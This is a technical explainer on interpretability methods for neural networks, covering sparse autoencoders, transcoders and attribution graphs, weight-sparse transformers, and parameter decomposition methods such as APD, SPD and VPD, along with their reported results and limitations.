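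Minimising the number of active latents and minimising the number of connections can favour different dictionaries. Suppose the network in the earlier example, which represents three colours and three shapes, has a later layer with six units, one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with separate latents for colours and shapes has an L0 of 2 and needs six connections to these units. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, has an L0 of 1 but needs 18 connections, because "red square" must connect to both "red" and "square". Both dictionaries use two connections on any single input, so the difference appears only when we count connections over all inputs.

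### Features of the activations or of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation will probably find the wrong features. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistical patterns, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computation. It suggests that one could define features of the model by choosing the decomposition that gives the whole network's causal graph the fewest edges, with separate modules for circuits that do different things.

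A network might take two inputs, x and y, and treat them as unrelated, even though the points (x, y) in its training data always lie on a complicated curve. An SAE may learn latents for segments of this curve, although the network doesn't use the curve. The circle of months may be a real example, since the statistics of text can produce it whether or not the model calculates with it.

Unused structure can also come from the network itself. Suppose ten neurons, each computing ReLU(ax + b) with its own a and b, together approximate x². Later layers use only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum that gives x², leaving the nine perpendicular directions unused. The ten activations alone don't show which direction matters. A reader who tried the example reported similar results, but could recover the direction from the gradients, which measure how the output depends on each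 neuron. In a real layer, thousands of such small circuits may overlap, and the unused directions could still look meaningful because they are active on related inputs.

Several readers objected that these problems are less serious than the title suggests. They argued that researchers can intervene on a feature to see whether the network uses it, and that knowing a network represents red squares is useful even if it handles colour and shape separately. The post's writers replied that the second argument applies equally to raw neurons, which represent the activations without error and contain every feature in some combination. They added that anyone who uses the network's later computation to find the right features has accepted their main point.

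They concede that theirs is "not a knockdown argument". An SAE also doesn't always merge features. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, separate latents give an L0 of 6 and combined ones give 9, so the separate latents are sparser. But an SAE would learn them for their sparsity, and the network might still use the combinations. The argument seems right about what a single layer's activations can prove, but it doesn't establish how often SAEs go wrong in practice.

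### From transcoders to attribution graphs

A transcoder uses more information about the computation than an SAE, which only reconstructs the activation it receives. The transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict that layer's output through a wide hidden layer with few active latents. These latents replace the layer's nonlinear neurons, so the direct effect of one latent on a later one is a simple multiplication.

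Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{j→ℓ} a_j, summed over layers j up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the latents' values, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. E_ℓ and D_{j→ℓ} are the encoder and decoder matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error at all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

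The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents, 235 of them active, had an error of 21.7 per cent. Replacing every MLP layer in the 18-layer model left its most likely next token unchanged on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy cases.

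That is too inaccurate to explain the original model directly, so they build a corrected version for each prompt and draw an attribution graph of how it reaches one next token:

1. Run the prompt and record the active latents. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations.
2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder misses part of an MLP layer's output. The corrected version now gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.
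3. Draw an edge from latent s to latent t with the weight a_s × w_{s→t}. Here a_s is the value of s, and w_{s→t} measures how strongly the directions that s writes match the one that t reads. A latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

An error node sends input to other nodes but receives none, so any path traced back to it stops there. For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the table of these weights, the influence of every node on every other one, over paths of any length, is

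B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges between those nodes responsible for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of a graph ends in error nodes. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and 20 per cent from an error node, and the latent gets 75 per cent of its own input from a word in the prompt and the rest from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that we can trace back to the prompt, which is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, and comes to 0.78. In one of the paper's example graphs, the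 replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt.

Pruning a graph lowers its completeness score. For a prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. Even 55 nodes are a lot to read, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

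For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the latents for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would predict. The interventions support partly separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, but they don't confirm every detail of how those paths produce a digit.

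### What attribution graphs leave out

The edges describe a simplified computation in which attention stays fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". For the same reason, the graphs don't show how the model chooses an answer in a multiple-choice question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and added it to the graphs.

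Inactive latents can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar people or things suppress latents for being unable to answer. A graph of active latents leaves out the suppressed ones unless a researcher already suspects they are important. Error nodes can also hide most of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

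Their interventions usually had the expected effects, but some of that agreement is automatic. With attention fixed, changing a latent is almost guaranteed to affect the latents it connects to directly, because each edge is a fixed weight. The informative test is whether the effect continues along the path as the graph predicts. Over 20 prompts, the graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect that removing one latent had on another.

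A broader test compared how the corrected replacement and the original model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This can happen even though the two models agree exactly on the original prompt. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level" but need to be more faithful.

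The size of a graph also depends on which nodes we choose. For a prompt about capital cities, the average path length from the prompt to the output was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful to the original model if that model really strengthens its representation of Copenhagen in stages.

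We might avoid the limits of single prompts by studying the fixed weights between latents. With millions of latents, though, many strong weights connect latents that are never active together, and these weights probably have no effect on real text. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by measuring how often two latents are active at the same time. The filter can also remove real connections through which one latent keeps another inactive.

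Despite these limits, researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. But basic transcoders don't fully answer the Apollo post. If an MLP layer only rotated the points on the unused curve, a transcoder could still learn latents for segments of the curve and predict where each one moves. The post's writers agree that basic transcoders share this problem, because they also choose latents for sparse activity and don't penalise connections.

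### Penalising the connections themselves

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, add such a penalty. They train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and keep the network's own MLP between them:

output latents = encode(MLP(decode(input latents)))

The Jacobian is the table of partial derivatives for this function. Its entry Jᵢⱼ measures how fast output latent i changes when input latent j changes slightly. The two SAEs share a loss:

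loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the layer's input x and output y, k is the number of active latents in each SAE, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full table would have about a billion entries per token. But only the entries between active latents matter, and with k = 32 there are 1,024. Training a pair therefore takes only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

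In tests on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. For the largest model, a λ of about 0.5 made connections much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse. Stronger penalties worsened reconstruction more, with nearly all of the added error in the SAE on the layer's output. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason open. Automated explanation scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

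They repeated the experiment on networks whose weights they had reset to random values. The trained networks had sparser Jacobians even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained networks. This suggests that sparse connections reflect something the network learned. The result is encouraging because Heap and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs get similar explanation scores on trained and random networks.

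However, a derivative describes only small changes. Suppose an output latent has the value ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are two input latents that both equal 0.4. Both derivatives are zero, so neither input appears to be connected to the output. But raising either input to 0.9 raises the output to 0.3. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian doesn't imply a sparse computation. To check how often the difference matters, they lowered individual input latents by 1, a large change given a median value of 2.5. The derivative predicted the size of the effect almost exactly in 97.7 per cent of cases.

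The check makes it unlikely that most of the missing connections reappear under larger changes. But it varies only one latent at a time, so it could miss effects that appear only when two latents change together. The penalty also made the relation between the two sets of latents more linear than it is with ordinary SAEs, so part of the simplicity comes from the choice of latents. Farnik and colleagues applied the method only to single MLP layers, so it doesn't yet trace a computation through a whole network.

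### Training networks with few weights

Another approach is to train the network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activity to about one in four units.

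In these models a node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every node outside it was fixed at its average activation. They usually required a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

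On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model with comparable training loss. They were sufficient for the tasks, because the models still did well when Gao and colleagues fixed everything else at its average. They were also necessary, because the models did much worse when the researchers removed only the circuit.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 edges in all, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes keep a single meaning on the full training data.

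A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. The model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct and surprising prediction is more convincing evidence for a circuit than its small size alone. The dense models may use a similar method, although different computations can fail in the same way.

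The 16-fold difference is in the number of edges between each model's own neurons and channels, which in a dense model are often polysemantic. The dense model's circuits might be equally small if they were described in better units. The result therefore shows that sparse training makes a network's own neurons and channels better units for explanation, but it does not show that dense networks perform the same tasks in a more complicated way.

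Sparse training also greatly reduces capability. At a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and predictions, but Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the best dense ones.

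To explain existing dense models, they therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with "bridges". At each attention and MLP layer, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. They also ran hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and trained the sparse model to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's. The two models therefore have to agree at every layer, not just in their final output. The results are preliminary, and a sparse model could pass these tests while computing each step differently from the dense model.

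### Describing one weight at a time

If a sparse network has only a few thousand or tens of thousands of nonzero weights, we could try to explain every one of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight, find the places in a text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for those places. For example, removing one weight changes the predictions near words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

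They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. Suppose the network's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.004 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, this recovers 75 per cent of the weight's effect. A rule passes if restoring the weight where it applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes the trivial rule "always".

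The strictest test repeats the measurement on ten new samples of text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0 per cent of the nonzero weights passed it. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent.) The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture and training text. In that comparison, 9.6 per cent of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, 0.4 per cent passed.

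Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short rule that passes. Many have almost no measurable effect, and among those with a large effect in the sparse models, roughly a quarter have a rule that passes. The rules also describe only when a weight matters. We can know that a weight is important after "shouted" without knowing what it contributes there or which other weights it works with.

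### Sparse factors of an ordinary network

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in an ordinary network without training a new one. They approximate a weight matrix W as a product of two matrices with mostly zero entries:

W ≈ AB

This puts a layer of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit i reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in column i of A and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in row i of B. The method chooses the entries to reproduce W's output on a small sample of real activations, so it prioritizes accuracy on the kinds of inputs the network actually receives.

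Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders and with Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition, matching the replacements on how well they preserved the model's predictions. Their method needed less than 1 per cent as much data. It also produced sufficient and necessary circuits with fewer edges on several language tasks, in models from GPT-2 small up to Qwen3.5-27B. It could replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, although this required further training of the nonzero entries to stop errors from building up.

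Counting edges somewhat favours Yan and colleagues' method. A transcoder latent normally reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream, so one latent in GPT-2 small has 1,536 edges even if its meaning is simple. A unit with a few edges to polysemantic neurons may be harder to understand than such a latent. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also often need fewer units, which is better evidence because the number of units doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

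Sparse connections are trivial to achieve if the units are unrestricted. For example, a layer that turns the inputs (p, q) into (2p + q, p + 2q) has four connections, because each output depends on both inputs. If we use p + q and p − q as the units instead, the layer multiplies the first by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so there are only two connections. Singular value decomposition finds such units for any weight matrix, including a random one, with at most one connection for each unit. But these units are usually active on nearly every input, and each is a mixture of nearly all the neurons.

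The methods exclude this solution in different ways. Jacobian SAEs allow only a few latents to be active at a time, weight-sparse transformers use the network's own neurons and channels as nodes, and Yan and colleagues limit how many neurons and channels each new unit can involve. A circuit with nine edges under one rule is therefore not necessarily simpler than a circuit with 90 edges under another.

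## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Yan and colleagues factor each weight matrix separately and limit how many neurons a new unit can involve. Parameter decomposition instead splits a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, with the aim that the network needs each part on only some inputs. A part can span any number of neurons or layers.

### Weights as a sum of parts

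We can list all of a network's weights as one long vector. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and a good set of components should meet four conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each component is simple, so that one component can't be the whole network.
- On any input, we can remove the unneeded components in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.

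Splitting the weights into mechanisms assumes that a network doesn't use all of its weights at once. This is plausible because a weight has no effect if it multiplies a zero or feeds a neuron that is switched off.

Take the layer from the beginning that stores three features in two neurons. Its weight matrix W has the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ as its columns, and we can split it by column:

W = [d₁ 0 0] + [0 d₂ 0] + [0 0 d₃]

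If only feature 2 is present, the input is (0, 1, 0), so the first and third parts multiply zeros and we can remove either or both. Each part also has rank one, meaning it reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Singular value decomposition can't find these three parts, because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

### Ranking components by attribution

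Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, in January 2025. For each batch of inputs, APD works as follows:

1. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. It keeps the components with the highest estimates, adds them up, and runs the network with only those weights.
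3. It adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output, all the components together sum to the original weights, and the active ones have low rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One had 50 neurons and had learned to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, so each neuron had to take part in several functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons as the original network. When they removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output usually changed little. It changed much more when they also removed the components for the active inputs. Some components partly computed a second function, so the separation wasn't complete.

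APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and this small example already used 130. The researcher also has to choose in advance how many components to keep, and a slightly wrong number spoils the result. APD relies on gradients, which only predict the effect of a small change in a component and can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing it. Even in a successful run on five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too short.

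### Removing random amounts

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ, summed over the subcomponents c

Each subcomponent reads the direction V_c and writes the direction U_c. Storing these two vectors takes far less memory than storing a copy of the network. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as in the example with three features.

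Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces gradient estimates with causal importance, a learned number g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. At 0, we should be able to remove any fraction of the subcomponent without affecting the output, and at 1 we shouldn't be able to remove any of it. A small neural network predicts g_c from how strongly the activation matches V_c.

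During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on. If its importance is 0.4, its mask can take any value between 0.4 and 1, and if its importance is 0, any value between 0 and 1. The network with masked weights has to reproduce the original output. This would be trivial if every importance were 1, so a penalty on the sum of |g_c|ᵖ pushes the importances towards zero.

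With SPD, the researcher no longer has to choose the number of active parts. The components are also no longer too short. In the example with five features, their lengths are within 1 per cent of the correct ones. One likely reason is that SPD penalises the importances and not the weights themselves.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a second test to check for feature splitting. They inserted a layer into the same small network, and this layer copies its two-dimensional input. A transcoder could describe the layer with more and more latents, each covering a narrower range of points. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the layer but used only two, the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can add up to the layer's weight matrix.

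SPD and APD decomposed the network with 50 neurons differently. Both split the weights going into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the weights coming out of the neurons into about 100 parts, whereas SPD split them into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together and so effectively formed one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's split of the outgoing weights was wrong because the number of active components was poorly chosen. They were originally unsure which result to expect, so the mechanisms may not be obvious even in a network built for testing.

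Nobody had yet applied SPD to a whole language model, and it had no automatic way to group subcomponents into larger components. Its results also varied with the random initialization when a function was spread over several layers. A more basic problem, which became clear later, was that random masks seldom include the combinations that do the most damage.

### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

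Removing all the unneeded components together and checking the output once would take much less computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., April 2026) uses its imagined lookup table, with one component for every data point, to show why this isn't enough.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose that its output is 3x₁ + x₂, so its weights are (3, 1), and that the data consist of two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 2). The correct outputs are 4 and 5. Here is a lookup table for this network:

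| Component | Weights | Contribution on (1, 1) | Contribution on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, supposedly needed only on (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B, supposedly needed only on (1, 2) | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| C, supposedly never needed | (−6, 1) | −5 | −4 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 4 | 5 |

On the input (1, 1), components B and C cancel, so component A alone gives the correct answer, as do all three together. The decomposition therefore passes if we remove B and C at the same time. But if we remove only C, the output is 9, and if we remove only B, it is −1.

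If we must be able to remove any combination of unneeded components, all three components count as needed on both inputs. The lookup table is then worse than the obvious decomposition into (3, 0) and (0, 1), which needs only two components.

This condition also lets us combine explanations. If we explain the first input with A and the second with B, then A and B together should explain both, but they give 9 each time. The parts (3, 0) and (0, 1) don't have this problem. In general, if a set of components S₁ explains one input and a set S₂ explains another, their union should give the right output on both. Without this property, a researcher could explain a network's behaviour on thousands of inputs one by one and still be unable to combine the explanations into an account of the network.

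### Searching for the worst combination

A network with thousands of subcomponents has far too many combinations of removals to test them all. Random masks give only a rough check because many of their errors cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, after training with random masks alone, they could still choose masks that made the network's predictions worse than random.

Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore searches for harmful masks during training. It repeatedly changes the values of r_c in the direction that most increases the KL divergence between the masked network's predictions and the original's. The decomposition then has to adapt to the masks that the search finds. The search can't remove a subcomponent whose importance is 1, since its mask is always 1. To save time, training carries the r_c values over from one batch to the next and updates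 them three times on each batch.

VPD also keeps track of the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. It treats this remainder as never needed, so the masks can remove it too. Training combines five losses:

- **Random reconstruction:** the KL divergence from the original predictions under random masks.
- **Adversarial reconstruction:** the same divergence under the masks found by the search.
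- **Importance:** the sum of |g_c|ᵖ, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that the sum gradually comes closer to a count of the needed subcomponents.
- **Frequency:** Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c), where s_c is the sum of |g_c|ᵖ for one subcomponent over the whole batch.
- **Remainder:** the squared size of whatever the subcomponents leave out of the weights.

The frequency loss is included because a rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent is needed at eight positions in a batch, four for each job. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the importance loss at 8 but lowers the frequency loss from 8 × log₂ 9, about 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues relate this penalty to description length, but they chose it largely because it worked.

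The network that predicts the importances is also much larger than before. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads the inputs to all the weight matrices at every position in the text. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the language model it was used on. A predictor this large could probably steer the output through its choice of masks. Bushnaq and colleagues say the needed subcomponents alone can easily give nearly perfect predictions if training rewards this directly. They leave that reward out because a good score would not show that the decomposition had captured the computation.

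### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large mixture of texts. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, had an importance above zero at any one position.

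The model's own loss was 2.71. The loss of the decomposed version depends on which subcomponents stay on:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| All | 2.72 |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| All, using the importances as masks | 2.99 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The first row shows little more than that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The third row matters more because it gives the loss for an explanation that uses only the 205 subcomponents marked as needed. That loss is 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training, so the subcomponents marked as unneeded still contribute something. Random masks give a lower loss because they leave those subcomponents partly on.

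Many subcomponents are easy to describe. One is active on forms of "to be", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". To compare subcomponents with transcoder latents, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders. The subcomponents scored better than the latents of transcoders trained end to end.

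VPD also works on attention layers, which MLP transcoders do not cover. Researchers usually study these layers one head at a time, but most of the subcomponents had weights in every head of their layer. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents favours attention to recent tokens in several heads. The network needs both subcomponents at more than 96 per cent of positions, so this behaviour belongs more to the whole layer than to the head that shows it most clearly.

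To test for feature splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary when the dictionary was made eight times larger. These subcomponent counts aren't directly comparable with the figure of 9,972, which defines "in use" by a subcomponent's average importance instead of how often it is active.

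They also compared the directions that units write to. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent for the smallest and largest VPD runs. The low VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because subcomponents from different runs are often not very similar, and a subcomponent with no close match can't have two. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence.

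### A fairer comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLP layers at once with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units. This was also true when they counted active units per MLP layer, or active parameters, to allow for the different sizes of the units.

But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while an ordinary transcoder trains on the output of one layer or several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions and tested them in three settings. In the "clean" setting, each transcoder receives the activation that the original model would have computed. In the "error-carrying" setting, it receives an activation that includes the errors of earlier transcoders. In the last setting, only one layer is replaced at a time. The table shows how much each replacement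 raised the loss, using the per-layer transcoders for the results in matching settings:

| Training | Tested in the same setting | Tested in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-carrying) |
| Transcoders, error-carrying inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean) |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four layers) |
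| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three settings | |

VPD no longer has a general advantage in this comparison. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raised the loss by about 0.23, while VPD raised it by about 0.42. But the transcoders did much worse in settings they hadn't been trained for. Those trained on error-carrying inputs had evidently learned to correct one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLP layers, and these corrections hurt performance on clean inputs.

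VPD's stability is an advantage when studying one part of a network while leaving the rest unchanged. Some of this stability may come from training, because the random and adversarial masks expose VPD to many kinds of partial replacement. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the three settings might also become more stable. Some also comes from the form of the decomposition, which keeps the network's own architecture and nonlinear steps, so VPD can't learn a computation that the original architecture couldn't perform.

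### Two jobs in one subcomponent

The frequency loss doesn't fully prevent polysemantic subcomponents. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that took part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their activation. Such a subcomponent writes in the direction U when the input aligns strongly with V, and in the direction −U when it aligns strongly with −V. Both computations fit in one rank-one matrix, so the limit on rank can't separate them.

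A single subcomponent can also do more than two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that runs 64 small circuits, one at a time, in layers of 21 neurons. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, and the weights for a whole group can add up to a single rank-one matrix. The importance loss is the same with one subcomponent for each group as with one for each circuit, because only one is needed at a time in either case. Strict monosemanticity fails here for much the same reason as in SAEs, which is that counting active units doesn't measure how much each one does.

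A mechanism can also be larger than one subcomponent, so Bushnaq and colleagues added a method that groups subcomponents by how often they are needed together, using description length to decide when to merge two groups. They did not tune this method carefully, and they seldom used it because most single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. The method compares subcomponents' importances only at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words.

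### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent really is a separate part of the computation, we should be able to change what it does and leave everything else alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent that is needed mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that makes the letter "o" more likely:

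W′ = W + (U_new − U) Vᵀ

The edit was meant to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", without changing how it uses colons elsewhere. It raised the probability of "o" but also had side effects on other tokens.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a standard method that learns a small low-rank change to the weights. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on tokens from the whole data set. Fine-tuning on 10 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit on nearby tokens but a worse one on the whole data set. Fine-tuning on 947 examples beat the hand edit on both.

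The comparison favours fine-tuning slightly more than it seems to, because the training examples were texts on which the chosen subcomponent was needed, and finding them had already required the decomposition. On the other hand, Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and most behaviours are probably less neatly separated. They think the approach is most promising where labelled examples are hard to get. The hand edit was the first they tried, and one that takes the following layer into account might do better.

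### How much robustness to demand

The largest gap between the goal and the result appears when the search for harmful masks runs for longer. To measure this, Bushnaq and colleagues started new searches on a batch of 128 texts:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The last two results are far worse than those of a model that gives every token the same probability, which would have a KL divergence of about 8. Because they come entirely from removing subcomponents that the decomposition marks as unneeded or partly unneeded, the decomposition fails by the strict definition.

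Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to pass the strict test, because small irrelevant effects can add up. Suppose a network has 1,000 circuits that play no real part in the current computation. Half add 0.01 to some value and half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. If a search removes only the circuits that subtract, the value rises by 5. To pass the strict test, a decomposition would have to list all 1,000 circuits as needed, which would make it useless as a short description.

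The search must use the same masks for every text in the batch, to keep it from exploiting such noise on any one text. The result after 320 steps is harder to dismiss because a single set of removals ruined the predictions across all 128 texts. The masks could still be partly tuned to that batch, since the search adjusted about 39,000 values on about 65,500 tokens. Trying the same masks on new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic.

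A search that is too weak is also misleading. In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to close an angle bracket in a formula. When they used the importances as masks, they found 14 subcomponents that together predicted the bracket, but the prediction failed completely when an adversarial search could switch other subcomponents on. When they accounted for such a search at an earlier position in the same formula, they selected 162 subcomponents. The set of 14 included some of the main paths but left out most of the computation.

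Their suggestion to test only realistic removals falls between these extremes. For instance, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents needed only for texts about biology. The model should then behave as before on other subjects. Damage from some strange combination of removals matters much less if nobody is likely to choose that combination.

This makes the required robustness depend on how the decomposition is used, but leaves open how to sample the removals that people are likely to make. One proposal is to concentrate the search on combinations of subcomponents that the model needs on other texts. This would directly test whether explanations of separate inputs can be combined, which was the original reason for the strict condition. It might not cover every edit, because an editor may remove only part of a mechanism.

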